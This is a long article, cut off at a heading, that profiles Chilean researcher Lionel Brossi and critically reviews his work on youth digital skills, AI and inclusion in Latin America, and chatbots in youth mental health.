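# Lionel Brossi: from youth media research to artificial intelligence and inclusion in Latin America

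## Brossi's training, university posts and move into AI

Lionel Brossi is an associate professor at the Faculty of Communication and Image of the Universidad de Chile, in Santiago. He trained in journalism, communication and comparative literature, and became known for his research on young people's use of digital media. Since about 2017 he has worked on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). He also directs the university's Fractal AI Lab, according to his current profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society. He is a Faculty Associate of the centre, a role for academics who take part in its work while holding a post elsewhere.

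In an interview published in the Santiago newspaper El Mercurio on 28 August 2023, Brossi said that people always start using technologies first and discover the social consequences later. He therefore wanted the social sciences, the humanities, communication and ethics to have a part in designing and developing AI, as well as in judging the results.

His main example was bias, the tendency of a system to treat some groups worse than others. Brossi attributed it partly to designers, who in his view are mostly white men from industrialised countries, and partly to data. He said that algorithms learn from material such as insults on social networks, which may look trivial, so a social problem becomes a technical one as well. He gave no figures for either claim and mentioned only in passing a system in the United States that tended to discriminate against African Americans. The point about data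 helps to explain why a communication scholar would take up the subject, since the discipline routinely studies what people write online and to whom.

When the interviewer asked about teachers who can no longer tell whether a pupil or a machine wrote an essay, Brossi turned to digital literacy, the ability to use digital technology and judge it critically. He includes knowledge of AI in this. The young people he had worked with in several countries in his earlier research learned about technology outside school. He thought formal teaching had yet to deal properly with social networks, a much older technology than AI.

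### Degrees and posts

*Lionel Ricardo Brossi*, an entry in the researcher database of Chile's national research agency, the Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo (ANID), has the fullest list of his qualifications. Brossi earned a journalism degree from the Universidad Austral de Chile in 2004, a master's in comparative literature from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2008, and a master's in communication from Austral in 2009. He completed a doctorate in literary theory and comparative literature at the Autònoma in 2012.

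He has worked at the Universidad de Chile since 2013. He headed postgraduate studies at its Instituto de la Comunicación e Imagen (ICEI) from 2016 to 2018, and in 2018 he became director of international relations.

Brossi told El Mercurio that as a teenager he had wanted to work with computers and make video games. He turned first to journalism and literature, and came back to the earlier interest during his doctorate, when he did digital ethnography, the study of communities through the websites, blogs and other material they put online. When he returned to Chile, the Universidad de Chile asked him to take charge of the digital area of its journalism degree. He gave this account in hindsight, on the day he was due to speak about AI to more than 1,200 secondary-school pupils, and it makes his career look tidier than it was. But the dates support it, since he finished the doctorate in 2012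 and started at the university the next year.

The ANID entry attaches present-day titles to some earlier years. It lists Brossi as an associate professor from 2013, but an undated early biography from Digitally Connected gives his title as assistant professor at ICEI, so he must have been promoted later. At the time of that biography, he was working on the Zero Bullying Program, an anti-bullying scheme in Chile, and directing a project on data visualisation in journalism. Digitally Connected, a network of the Berkman Klein Center and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, also supported a book by Zucchetti, Lombana and colleagues (2018), with Brossi among the editors.

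There is a similar problem with the international relations post, which ANID places in the Faculty of Communication and Image from 2018, four years before the faculty existed. Rosa Devés, rector of the Universidad de Chile, said in an October 2023 speech that the university's School of Journalism prepared the way for ICEI, which in turn made the faculty possible.

ICEI became a faculty over the course of 2022. The Senado Universitario of the Universidad de Chile voted 29 to none for the new faculty on 26 May, according to its *Cuenta Plenaria N°675* (2022), and the university created it by decree on 14 June. María Loreto Rebolledo directed ICEI until 1 September and took office as the faculty's dean on 2 September, under the university's *Decreto TRA N° 309/215/2022* (2022). In practice, the changeover therefore happened in early September 2022, and publications that place Brossi at ICEI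 and at the faculty refer to the same academic unit under successive names.

Brossi has also written about subjects other than technology. ANID's list of his publications includes articles on Alto al SIMCE (the campaign against Chile's standardised school test) and on how presidential speeches in Chile made the existing order seem legitimate, as well as a book on sexual diversity in the media.

The list has no dates, so it is hard to say how far these interests overlapped with the digital ones. The title of an article on body shape and image suggests that they did, since it sets fitness culture beside "Pro Ana/Mia", the online communities that promote anorexia and bulimia. AI is still only part of Brossi's work. His ANID entry lists his research lines as technology and youth, technology and education, AI for social inclusion, digital skills, and the quality of information.

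### Harvard and the turn to AI

Brossi dates his move into AI to 2017, when he worked at Harvard on a project about the ethics and governance (the rules and institutions through which a society steers a technology) of AI. He told El Mercurio that he had not left the subject since. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ended its 2016–17 year by launching a large interdisciplinary programme on the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence with the MIT Media Lab and partners across Harvard, according to its annual report (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

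El Mercurio did not name Brossi's project, but the project was very probably part of this initiative, since its subject and date match closely. His role is less clear because neither the interview nor the ANID entry describes his tasks.

His formal position at Harvard is also uncertain. El Mercurio described the project as part of a "posdoctorado" (postdoctorate), but ANID doesn't list one. It lists a Faculty Associate post at Harvard Law School that began in 2016 and is shown as current. ANID classes that post as "other" and his Universidad de Chile job as full time.

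The word "posdoctorado" is the reporter's and doesn't appear in the direct quotations from Brossi. It may be a loose name for the affiliation, or Brossi may have spent time at Harvard that he left out of his ANID entry. The affiliation is more reliable because the centre's profile confirms it. The timing of his turn to AI is the same in either case, since by ANID's dates he was already a Faculty Associate when the initiative began.

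One of the centre's concerns in those years was inclusion, here meaning a fair share for all groups in access to technology, in its benefits and in decisions about it. On 8–10 November 2017, the centre and the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro led a Global AI & Inclusion Symposium there on behalf of an international network of internet research centres. *Bibi Reisdorf at the Global AI & Inclusion Symposium* (Reisdorf, 2017) is a participant's account of the three days. The first day was for agreeing on what AI and inclusion mean, the second for opportunities and obstacles, and the third for future research and education.

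Much of the discussion was about how exclusion gets into a system while people are building it. Desabafo Social, a Brazilian non-profit that works on social justice with young people, showed videos of racist bias in the search functions of photo-sharing sites. Reisdorf gave the example of the airport body scanner. A security agent has to choose male or female before a passenger steps in, and the scanner then compares the body with typical examples of that sex. It marks anyone who fits neither pattern as suspicious, and they get searched by hand. Participants also discussed face recognition that was very accurate for white men but much less accurate for black women, and the lack of a minimum standard to stop anyone from using it.

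The symposium itself had some of the same trouble. Reisdorf reported that every region of the world was represented, but that Western perspectives still predominated and few participants came from China.

Brossi's 2023 remarks about biased data and narrow groups of designers closely resemble this discussion. Such arguments were common by then among people who studied AI and society, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where he got them. Reisdorf's account does not mention Brossi, so it is unclear from it whether he was in Rio.

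The centre's profile links him to several of its projects, including Youth and Media, which covers research and advocacy on people aged 12 to 18, and the Digital Citizenship+ Resource Platform, a collection of learning tools on safety, privacy, information quality and creative expression. Another project helps people in government with problems caused by new digital technology. Brossi thus added AI to an existing interest in youth and pursued both through the centre. He was also active in Conectados al Sur, a Latin American network on young people and digital technology.

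### IA+SIC

Back in Santiago, Brossi and his ICEI colleague Ana María Castillo founded and directed a research group, the Núcleo Inteligencia Artificial, Sociedad, Información y Comunicación (IA+SIC). About a year later, they described its purpose in the Universidad de Chile's *Núcleo Inteligencia Artificial y Sociedad [IA+SIC]* and mentioned work under way since 2020 and plans for 2021. That puts the founding in 2019 or early 2020, two or three years after Brossi's first AI project at Harvard.

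At the time, Chile's government was preparing a national AI policy, and a commission on the country's future, under Senator Guido Girardi, had proposed its own AI strategy. Castillo and Brossi presented the group as a response to these efforts. It aimed to study, from the standpoint of ethics and human rights, the opportunities and difficulties that AI might bring to people, communities and society, and to explain its research to the public.

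More specifically, members aimed to follow new AI technologies and how organisations used them, paying particular attention to ethics, governance and Chile's social development. They also planned to teach and to support ethical AI policies in Chile and the wider region. Castillo and Brossi hoped to build a community around AI ethics and governance that would include policymakers, academics, civil society and private companies. They wanted AI systems to respect equity, diversity and pluralism. These aims come from the founders' own statement, which is good evidence of the group's intentions but little evidence of how well it achieved them.

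In its first year the group advised Chilean and international bodies on policy. With Wikimedia Chile, it launched a webcast, *Utopías dentro y fuera de las pantallas* ("Utopias on and off the screen"), in which leaders of international organisations discussed education, rights, ethics and open data in relation to AI.

Its research was broader than its name. Castillo and Brossi listed four current projects:

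- Hablatam, on young people's digital skills and gaps in online content in Latin America, with money from Uruguay's national research agency and the Fundación Ceibal, a Uruguayan education foundation;
- Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy, with Norwegian research funding;
- a study of young people, digital media and public discussion of the pandemic, in partnership with the Heidelberg Center for Latin America and IMHAY, a Chilean research centre;
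- a project on the ethical problems that AI in education poses for undergraduate teaching, which the Universidad de Chile itself funded.

Only the last has AI in its title. The others could have belonged to any group that studied digital media and society, and some probably began before IA+SIC. The new group seems to have gathered work its members were already doing, or were well placed to do, and given it a common direction.

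### The Fractal AI Lab

El Mercurio still described Brossi as director of IA+SIC in August 2023. The centre's current profile lists only the Fractal AI Lab, or Lab Fractal, where he leads research on AI, digital media, creativity, youth and society. He was its director by March 2026, when he signed an open letter as "Director LabFractal". Neither the letter nor the profile includes the lab's founding date or any reference to IA+SIC, so it is unclear whether the lab replaced IA+SIC, grew out of it or started separately.

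Creativity is the most noticeable addition to the themes of IA+SIC. In his 2023 talk to the school pupils, Brossi planned to show, among other things, how young people could use generative AI, which produces text or images from short instructions, for creative work. He also performs as an electronic music DJ and sound artist under the name UNLIO, using field recordings and modular synthesisers to explore soundscapes, ecology and the agency of machines. The same profile lists him as a member of HEMISPHERES, an academic network under the European Union's Erasmus+ Jean Monnet programme.

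In 2026, Brossi signed an open letter about AI at his own university, the Universidad de Chile. In *Carta abierta a las candidaturas a la Rectoría*, the university's Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria complained that AI was almost absent from the campaign for rector. Fifty academics and staff signed, many of them from computer science, medicine, law and education. Brossi was one of two from the Faculty of Communication and Image.

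The signatories wanted the university to treat AI as a strategic question, not just a technical or administrative one. They called for it to do more of its own AI research and to provide training across the university that would also protect critical reading, argument and independent intellectual work. They worried that relying on private platforms could weaken the university's control over its data and its freedom to make its own decisions. They asked for urgent attention to how AI tools affect young people's cognitive abilities, and argued that unequal access to AI was a matter of educational justice for a public university.

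The group wrote the letter together and acknowledged that opinion within the university ranged from optimistic to critical. The letter cannot be read as Brossi's personal programme, although its passages on young people and unequal access are close to subjects he worked on before AI.

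## Regional youth research: from digital skills to a book on AI

Brossi moved from youth research to AI with a fairly stable group of colleagues. Most of them belonged to Conectados al Sur, the Latin American and Caribbean branch of Digitally Connected. ITS Rio, the Brazilian institute that helped lead the 2017 symposium in Rio, says on its *Hablatam* project page that the network's members come from universities, NGOs, companies, governments and civil society. Brossi co-directed the network for a time.

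The group produced a book on digital inclusion in 2018 and one on AI in 2019. Its five-country study of digital skills was also under way by 2019. Bogotá-based media scholar Andrés Lombana, Ezequiel Passeron of the Argentine NGO Faro Digital and Sandra Cortesi of the Berkman Klein Center worked on all three projects.

### The 2018 book on inclusion

Brossi edited *Jóvenes, transformación digital y formas de inclusión en América Latina* with Alessia Zucchetti and six others for Uruguay's Fundación Ceibal. Nearly 400 people answered the call for proposals. The book has 37 articles, a mix of research, essays and accounts of practical projects, under six themes that run from identity and learning to privacy and the digital economy.

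The editors asked what digital inclusion projects had achieved for young people in the region, where they had fallen short, and which practices might include more people. They also asked how young people could learn to live responsibly with others online, and how parents and teachers could help.

In the foreword, María José Ravalli of UNICEF Argentina explained the book's idea of inclusion. She wrote that young people needed equipment, a connection and digital literacy, but also had to be able to participate fully in society and influence the matters that affected them and their communities. Migration, disability, ethnic origin and sexual orientation could exclude people, as could technological barriers.

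Brossi himself contributed a short introduction to the section on civic participation, written with Passeron and his ICEI colleague Andrea Valdivia. They argued that the line between online and offline life was fading, and that active civic or political participation would be very hard to imagine without social networks. Young people could use images, video and text to tackle problems in their own communities, although income, place and schooling gave them unequal chances to do so. The introduction does not mention AI. The six chapters that follow it include studies of social media in Brazilian favelas and of indigenous languages online.

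Brossi, Valdivia and Passeron gave no data for their claim about participation. The book could not really have supplied any, because the editors put it together from an open call. Such a collection is a good guide to what interested researchers and practitioners in the region, but it can't reliably show how many young people did the things it describes.

### Hablatam

Hablatam examined some of these questions in schools. It covered the skills young people had, lacked and wanted, the online content they could not find, and the ways they searched for, checked and shared information. Brossi was the lead researcher, and Mauricio Olivera of Uruguay's Universidad de la República was co-lead. Brossi also ran an undergraduate seminar on the project at ICEI, and its students helped with the workshops.

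ITS Rio did the research in Brazil, ICEI in Chile, and Faro Digital with the local Wikimedia chapter in Argentina. The ISUR centre at the Universidad del Rosario covered Colombia, and Olivera's university covered Uruguay. Cortesi sat on a committee of experts. The results for the four Spanish-speaking countries are in *Informe final de investigación*, by Brossi, Olivera and colleagues, and those for Brazil are in *Hablatam*, by Albu, Cerqueira and colleagues.

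| | Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay (joint totals) | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 20, with more than 250 students | 3, with 54 students |
| Focus groups | 16, with 107 students | 2, with 11 students |
| Interviews with school staff | 8, two in each country | None |
| Household survey | None | 602 young people |

Brossi, Olivera and colleagues did not break the student totals down by country, so readers cannot tell how many students a statement about Uruguay, for example, is based on. The focus-group participants were 12 to 18 years old and went to urban schools in traditionally marginalised communities. In Brazil, by contrast, the workshops took place in a school for scholarship pupils, a federal state school and an upper-class private school, so differences between Brazil and its neighbours may be due to social class.

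Only the Brazilian survey used a representative sample. Interviewers visited homes in eight metropolitan regions and the Federal District in October 2019. They spoke only to 12- to 18-year-olds who had used WhatsApp in the previous three months, so the survey left out the least connected young people.

The researchers tried to avoid an adult-centric method, one that adults design from their own point of view without listening to the young people concerned. Albu and colleagues thought ordinary semi-structured interviews would put the interviewer's knowledge above the teenager's. In their workshops, students built imaginary universes in which each "world" stood for a type of online activity. The facilitators compiled a dictionary of the students' own terms from the results, checked it with the focus groups and then wrote the survey questions.

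The students' categories included gossip, picking fights and looking people up online, which few adults would have listed as digital skills.

### The participation gap

Albu and colleagues considered the "participation gap" one of the most persistent obstacles to young people's involvement online. Some young people have poor access to digital technology, and some have had little chance to learn how to use it. Both problems reinforce existing inequalities by keeping these young people from taking part.

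In the survey, 28% of adolescents in the poorest social classes, which Brazilian researchers label D and E, had no internet at home. In these classes, 33% of adolescents said a bad connection held back their learning, compared with 16% in the richest classes, A and B. For a bad phone or computer, the figures were 35% and 18%.

Access also affected what young people could do about false news. Albu and colleagues asked those who did not always check the news they received on WhatsApp why they didn't. Of those with a poor connection, 40% said they had no internet at the time, compared with 18% of those with a good one. Adolescents who went online only by phone were also less likely to check a story on Google (71%, compared with 81% of other adolescents).

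Albu and colleagues suggested zero rating as a possible explanation. Under this practice, Brazilian phone companies don't count WhatsApp and social networks toward a customer's data limit. A teenager whose data has run out can still receive a dubious story but can't open the news site that would disprove it. The explanation is plausible, but the ten-point difference over Google is weak support for it, because the survey's four-point margin of error applies to the whole sample and is wider for subgroups. The 22-point difference over missing internet is much more reliable.

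Most respondents (92%) had learned digital skills by trying things out alone, and 73% had learned from friends, siblings or cousins. Only 25% mentioned teachers, but this rose to 33% in the poorest classes, where young people had fewer other places to learn. Of all respondents, 39% had shared false news that they believed at the time. Among those who had found out that a story was false, 71% said they had warned others. Albu and colleagues took this as a sign that young people can help to fight misinformation, though people tend to overstate their own good deeds.

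In the other four countries, Brossi, Olivera and colleagues distinguished between knowing how something works (*saber cómo*) and being able to use that knowledge to change a situation (*saber hacer*). A pupil who can describe the spell checker from a school computing class has the first ability, and shows the second by using it on a story for the writing site Wattpad.

They concluded that the students had little *saber hacer* (know-how). The students had enough skill for entertainment and social life, but seldom used it to plan or create much. Digital work at school mostly meant looking things up, copying and pasting, though a programming workshop in Uruguay was an exception.

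This is probably too harsh. The same researchers found students who edited videos, ran pages and tailored posts to a particular audience, and Colombian students who got online through a neighbour's wi-fi. They also relied on what students said in discussion instead of setting them tasks. Students often did not think of searching as something they had learned until the moderator raised it, so a student who could not describe a strategy may still have had one.

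Some students followed groups concerned with injustices, but none described regular action beyond that, and those who joined groups mostly read. For these students, at least, being on social networks had not led to the kind of civic participation that Brossi, Valdivia and Passeron had hoped for in the 2018 introduction. However, many were still young, and teenagers may not talk about politics in a focus group at school.

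Students found it hard to connect the term "content gap" with their lives, even after the researchers gave examples and changed the questions. Most talked about barriers such as having no wi-fi, no device of their own or no money for downloads. The main gap they identified was that some tutorials and game instructions existed only in English, and they did not consider it very important. This was a useful result because the researchers wanted to start from young people's own views but had introduced this concept themselves.

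### The pandemic and later figures

The second phase of Hablatam was supposed to bring teachers and students together to discuss the results and draw lessons for schools, but the pandemic made this impossible. With the agreement of Uruguay's national research agency, the team instead interviewed eight school leaders and teachers by video and held two online meetings for school staff on 1 and 4 December 2020. Brossi, Olivera and colleagues give the attendance as 68 in one passage and 61 in another, and report that most participants were from Colombia.

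The change gave the project timely evidence about remote schooling. Teachers had started with the WhatsApp groups they already used, kept printed guides for pupils without access, and taught one another the new platforms. Some teachers found that they handled these platforms better than the students they had considered experts. Uruguayan staff said the official platform, CREA, was of little use to the many pupils who could not connect to it. Some pupils in the region had left school to help their families earn money.

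But the students took no part in the final phase, in which adults discussed material that had come mostly from them. The team had little choice because of the lockdowns, but this was a real loss for a study that had worked so hard to hear from young people directly.

Hablatam's figures are now old. The team planned to continue in 2021 with a Wikimedia Foundation grant, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Hablatam* (2022) now lists the project as "put to rest". More recently, Claro, Cabello and Castro Grau (2026), in *Experiencia digital en la niñez y adolescencia en América Latina*, compared national surveys from the Kids Online research network for CEPAL, the UN's regional economic commission. The surveys covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, along with Bolivia and Costa Rica, but not Colombia.

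Home internet access had passed 90% in most of the six countries. Access to computers for study was more unequal, and poorer children were much less likely to have one. TikTok, which Hablatam's students had only begun to use, had joined WhatsApp and YouTube among the main platforms.

Skills had changed less. Most children felt confident about finding information and dealing with others online, but Claro and colleagues found that outside Argentina and Uruguay, fewer than half felt able to upload videos or music they had made. This fits Hablatam's description of young people who use a lot of digital content but create little, although both studies rely on what children say about themselves. Some of the comparison's data are also several years old, and Chile's home-access figures date from 2022.

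Claro and colleagues also studied AI chatbots, which Hablatam was too early to cover. They found that knowledge and use of chatbots followed the same pattern of inequality as other digital skills, so the participation gap seems to have carried over to the new technology.

### The 2019 book on AI

Hablatam and the book on AI are better understood as parallel projects by overlapping teams, with Conectados al Sur and ITS Rio among the supporters of both. *Inteligencia artificial y bienestar de las juventudes en América Latina* (Brossi, Dodds and Passeron, 2019), a collection, came out in the year of Hablatam's Brazilian fieldwork. Brossi had by then worked on AI for two years, so Hablatam's results can't have led him to the subject.

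The most detailed account of the book is a review by the psychologist Yadira Palenzuela Fundora. Palenzuela Fundora (2020), in *Reseña*, counted 46 authors and 276 pages, in five parts:

- what AI is and is not, with three articles;
- AI and the inclusion or exclusion of young people, with five;
- education, with four;
- wellbeing, security and privacy, with five;
- transmedia narratives (stories told across several platforms), with six.

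The book describes AI as it was in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Contributors wrote about Netflix recommendations, a voice assistant for cultural archives and an automated tutor at Mexico's national university. The introductory part distinguishes narrow AI, which does one task well, from general AI, which would have all the abilities of a human mind. It wrongly gives the robots of Boston Dynamics as its example of general AI. Those robots could move impressively but had nothing like human intelligence. Palenzuela Fundora repeats the example without comment.

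Several chapters covered problems familiar from the skills research. Bonilla and Crovo, from Argentina, wrote about young people who search the internet without knowing that algorithms select what they see. Hablatam treated weak searching mainly as a lack of skill, but Bonilla and Crovo also considered the role of the search system and argued that algorithms help reproduce offline inequalities online.

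Brossi and Dodds made this argument more broadly in the part on inclusion. A few private companies, mainly in the United States and China, own the infrastructure through which young people communicate. This infrastructure shapes the social relations of people with and without access to it. Brossi and Dodds therefore thought it was a serious mistake to discuss users' political and cultural development while neglecting the infrastructure.

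If they are right, lessons in digital skills can have only a limited effect. A pupil who has learned how to check a news story may still be unable to do it on a phone plan that covers only WhatsApp. The Brazilian survey supports this view, since access was associated with differences in how young people checked the news.

Even so, infrastructure doesn't fully determine what young people can do online. The Colombian students who borrowed a neighbour's wi-fi got around the limits of their own connection, and Hablatam also heard from teenagers who pirated games they could not afford. Such workarounds get people online but don't change who owns the platforms.

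### Palenzuela Fundora's criticisms

Palenzuela Fundora called the book an obligatory reference on its subject. She also worked on Hablatam's Chilean team, which Brossi led, so her praise carries somewhat less weight. Her criticisms are more persuasive, since a colleague had little to gain from making them.

She objected first that the authors defined AI carefully but left "youth" and "wellbeing" vague. Some used "young people" only to name their research subjects or target audience, while others relied on age ranges and stages of development.

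The group's other work is similarly loose. Ravalli's foreword to the 2018 book cites figures for people aged 15 to 24 and for everyone under 18, while Hablatam studied people aged 12 to 18. The difference matters because a privacy rule that suits a 12-year-old may be absurd for a 24-year-old. Palenzuela Fundora found that several chapters tied wellbeing to opportunities for inclusion without developing the idea much further. That makes it hard to judge whether an AI system improves wellbeing.

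She also pointed out that Brazilians wrote all five articles in the part on privacy, and wondered how far behind the other countries were. Her criticism of that part is fair, but the book as a whole was less one-sided. In the part on inclusion, Rocha and Guío drew on their work in Colombia to propose legal protection for children's data and rights. The imbalance may also reflect the editors' contacts more than the state of research elsewhere, since ITS Rio supported the book.

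Her last complaint, a political one, was that the editors should have been more open about their own position and should have more sharply challenged the multinationals that own most AI algorithms, the region's governments and particular institutions. By her own account, the book did criticise the concentration of ownership, object to leaving privacy to young people themselves, and include Rocha and Guío's call for regulation. But the chapter on Netflix, as she describes it, treated one of those multinationals fairly gently, focusing mainly on how the company combines AI with other research methods to improve its recommendations.

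## Interview studies of AI in the lives of young people and workers

Hablatam's researchers asked teenagers about the phones and platforms they used in daily life. A few years later, for *Chilean Youth's Perspectives Towards AI and Robots*, Brossi, Castillo Hinojosa and Takahashi (2023) interviewed 30 young Chileans about the lives they hoped to lead in 2050 and about AI and robots, which young people knew much less well.

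### GenZAI and the Chilean interviews

Toshie Takahashi directs Project GenZAI, the international project behind the survey. She is a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo and, like Brossi, a Faculty Associate of the Berkman Klein Center. The project's name combines Generation Z with AI, and *genzai* is also Japanese for "now". The organisers aimed to reach 10,000 young people in eight countries, working with partners at Cambridge and Stanford and using money from the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme.

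The researchers began in 2021 with Japan, Britain and the United States, and from 2022 added Chile, China, Singapore, Italy and Spain. They wanted to know which views of AI young people share across cultures and which are specific to one culture. The Chilean article covers a very small group compared with the 1,250 people each country would contribute if the target were split equally.

All 30 participants lived in cities. Fifteen were male, 14 female and one non-binary, and their incomes ranged from low to upper-middle, with some not stated. Brossi and colleagues used a structured questionnaire, online or in person, then transcribed the answers and grouped them by theme, such as worries about automation or hopes for the future. This method, called thematic analysis, is good at showing the range of opinion in a group, but it can't show how common each opinion is among young Chileans.

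### Assistants, not replacements

Most participants said they knew little about AI. They tended to picture robots as physical machines and AI as something less tangible, such as algorithms or programming, although some saw no difference. A 13-year-old boy gave a house that does everything as an example of AI and an automatic vacuum cleaner as an example of a robot. Others remembered a robot called Sophia or the film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*.

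When asked about particular uses, the participants gave similar answers across very different fields. They welcomed machines as assistants but rejected them as replacements for people.

Opinions varied most clearly on education. A 13-year-old girl thought a robot would mark better than a teacher, because teachers make mistakes. A 23-year-old man couldn't think of anything a robot would be particularly useful for, and said teaching had to be a person's job. Participants liked the idea of faster marking to a single standard, but they did not want machines to decide who gets into university, because people would also consider an applicant's emotional qualities.

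In health care, they saw a use for AI in diagnosing and monitoring patients. Some imagined robots that could perform complex operations on people in remote areas. A 21-year-old woman preferred robots that would support surgeons and nurses without replacing them entirely. Participants thought patients needed human contact and empathy to trust whoever was treating them.

They took a similar view of care for old people. They thought robots could help with eating, dressing, bathing and cleaning, and perhaps with mental exercises, which would leave human carers more time for delicate tasks. They were more doubtful about robots for conversation. A 14-year-old girl worried that old people who relied on robots for company might lose touch with other people. Participants also thought robots lacked the empathy to look after children, though some thought one could be useful to a single parent.

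They expected robots to take some jobs in shops and restaurants and to create others in building and repairing machines. They wanted machines to do the repetitive, dangerous and boring tasks so that people could do the creative ones. They also wanted companies to take responsibility for mistakes made by their driverless cars. They were generally cautious, but one 12-year-old boy imagined a future in which robots or AI did every job. He talked mainly about the comfort and free time technology would give him.

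Participants had high hopes for what AI could do for the environment. They suggested machines that could clear up rubbish, end droughts or clean the atmosphere, and a 14-year-old boy wanted to send robots into fires in place of people. The abstract describes strong concern about how AI and robots may affect the environment, but the answers in the article are mostly about the good they might do, and the electricity that AI uses does not come up.

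### Ages, counts and dates

The article is inconsistent about its participants' ages. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 23, but the methods section gives 12 to 17 and places every participant at primary or secondary level. The article also quotes people aged 21 and 23. A boy listed as 12 talks about the time "when I was in school", so his listed age is probably wrong.

Brossi and colleagues accept that future research should look at age differences. Readers of this study can't separate children's views from those of young adults, which matters for questions such as who should teach, where the sceptic was 23 and the enthusiast was 13.

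The article also describes opinions as held by "most", "the majority" or "some", without giving numbers. The contrast between assistants and replacements appears in so many fields that the questionnaire may have encouraged it, or the researchers may have sorted the answers that way.

The quotations are only a limited check on this, because the team used ChatGPT to improve the transcriptions and translations. Brossi and colleagues say that the changes did not alter the meaning, but they probably did affect the wording of a 12-year-old boy's comment about "human-operated jobs".

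The article also gives no dates for the interviews. Chile joined GenZAI in 2022 at the earliest, and the journal received the manuscript on 14 May 2023, so the interviews took place between those dates. Some or all of them may have come after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The answers suggest that, whenever the study was done, chatbots were not yet an ordinary part of these young people's lives. They talked about Alexa, film robots and vacuum cleaners. Most found chatbots entertaining, though some had noticed that a chatbot could learn to be rude. Nobody in the quotations describes using one for homework. The study therefore probably records what young people expected of AI before they used it much.

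### Studies from elsewhere in Latin America

Later research broadly agrees with the Chilean findings. Mateus, Leon and Paucar (2025), in *Imaginarios adolescentes y juveniles sobre la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, reviewed 19 works, ten of them from Latin America, and did no new survey. They planned to focus on adolescents but found so few studies in the region that they widened the age range to 10 to 24. They found a similar mix of enthusiasm, especially about education, and worry about jobs, privacy and ethics. They did not cite the Chilean study, so their findings do not simply repeat its results.

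Mexican adolescents in the review attributed feelings and even life to AI, whereas the Chileans objected to robots in caring jobs because robots have no feelings. The Mexican result needs checking. Mateus and colleagues took it from the 2019 book that Brossi co-edited, but their reference gives the wrong initials for him and a different publisher from the one in Brossi's own reference list.

Students in Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Ecuador also felt that politicians and the media debated AI without listening to them. The Chilean article has little on this, but its participants asked for regulation and for clear responsibility when machines go wrong.

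### Chatbots, sexuality and mental health

In his August 2023 interview with El Mercurio, Brossi described a paradox. Young people accepted that humans were irreplaceable in emotional matters. But they said they felt more comfortable chatting with a bot that could inform them or direct them to the right help on subjects they found hard to discuss with adults, such as sexuality or mental health.

He was answering a question about how Chilean minors saw AI in his team's research, so a reader would probably take this as a finding of the GenZAI study. The article, published four months later, doesn't mention sexuality or a preference for bots in mental health. Brossi may have drawn on answers that the team left out, or on other research, since his talk that day was to cover several studies. He was also an adjunct researcher at IMHAY, which works on young people's mental health. Without a published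 source, the claim rests on his own account of what young people said.

The interviewer then asked about a suicide-prevention campaign. Brossi cited Todo Mejora, a Chilean foundation that supports young people from sexual and gender minorities. He said that chats with the foundation had risen by 400% in a year while telephone contacts stayed level. He concluded that young people preferred chat and that public policy should therefore develop such tools.

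But people answered those chats. Todo Mejora's helpline, Hora Segura ("Safe Hour"), began in 2015 after adolescents asked for help through the foundation's Facebook account and a group of psychologists took turns replying. By the time of Todo Mejora's *Informe Programa Hora Segura 2019-2020* (2021), 80 volunteer professionals were each giving an hour a week. The foundation's social director wrote that they wanted to be the adult voice they had needed at 15.

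Software played a minor part. Todo Mejora's *Resumen Ejecutivo Bi Anual Programa Hora Segura 2020-2021* (2025) describes an automatic message that sent the timetable and details of other helplines to people who wrote outside opening hours. Researchers also used language-processing software to study distress in past conversations, but that software did not reply to anyone.

A rise in chats to Hora Segura is therefore evidence that young people like to write, but it doesn't show whether they would rather write to a machine. Writing appeals to a teenager at home with a hostile family because nobody can overhear it. Todo Mejora also cited research that found people disclose more online, where they are anonymous and unseen.

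The 400% figure is hard to trace. Todo Mejora's *Resumen Ejecutivo Hora Segura 2017* reports a rise of 150% for that year. Between August 2020 and December 2021, volunteers held 5,414 conversations of at least ten messages, or about 320 a month. Todo Mejora's *Informe Programa Hora Segura 2022-2023* (2025) reports 3,884 conversations in two years, or about 160 a month. The counting rules may differ, but these totals show no sign of a fivefold rise shortly before the interview.

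Brossi may have meant the start of the pandemic, or a different count. The telephone part of his comparison is also puzzling, because people reached Hora Segura in 2019–2020 through an app, Facebook and the foundation's website.

His practical argument is stronger. He thought automated tools might help when a service is closed or can't keep up with demand. In 2020–2021 Hora Segura was open 40 hours a week and received 21,303 requests, almost four times the number of conversations its volunteers held. Some of the requests that didn't lead to conversations came from people who only wanted information or broke off early, so there was probably some unmet need, but less than the gap suggests.

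Brossi's conditions for such tools were extreme care, constant human auditing and, for mental health, design supervised by professionals. He did not say what the auditing would involve. Reading a sample of conversations a month later, for example, might improve the tool but would come too late to help someone in crisis.

Since then, many young people have turned to general chatbots for this kind of help. A column in Ara (2026) cites a RAND report from the United States in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used one for help or advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The La Nación editorial *El lado siniestro de ChatGPT* cites a British study in which one in four vulnerable adolescents would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

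The British figure is closer to Brossi's claim than anything from Todo Mejora, though three in four did not have that preference. Mateus and colleagues also describe young people who valued a mental-health chatbot because it was always available but wanted to keep a human element. That finding comes from a study of northern, circumpolar areas, so it is weak evidence about Chile.

### A thesis on suicide prevention

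*Uso de sistemas chatbots para la detección y prevención del suicidio* (2026), a thesis for the professional title of journalist at Brossi's university, is about how young people interact with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It aimed to find out whether these chatbots could help detect signs of suicidal thinking in what people write, and whether they could play a complementary role in supporting young people and preventing later crises. The abstract describes a plan to analyse users' messages but reports no results.

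Brossi probably supervised the thesis. His name appears in the citation line of the university's repository entry, but the author and adviser fields are blank. He is very unlikely to be the student, since ANID lists his own journalism degree under 2004.

The four chatbots are general-purpose products, unlike the purpose-built tool Brossi had in mind in 2023. Even if they recognised distress well, that alone would not meet his conditions on auditing and professional supervision.

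### Delivery workers

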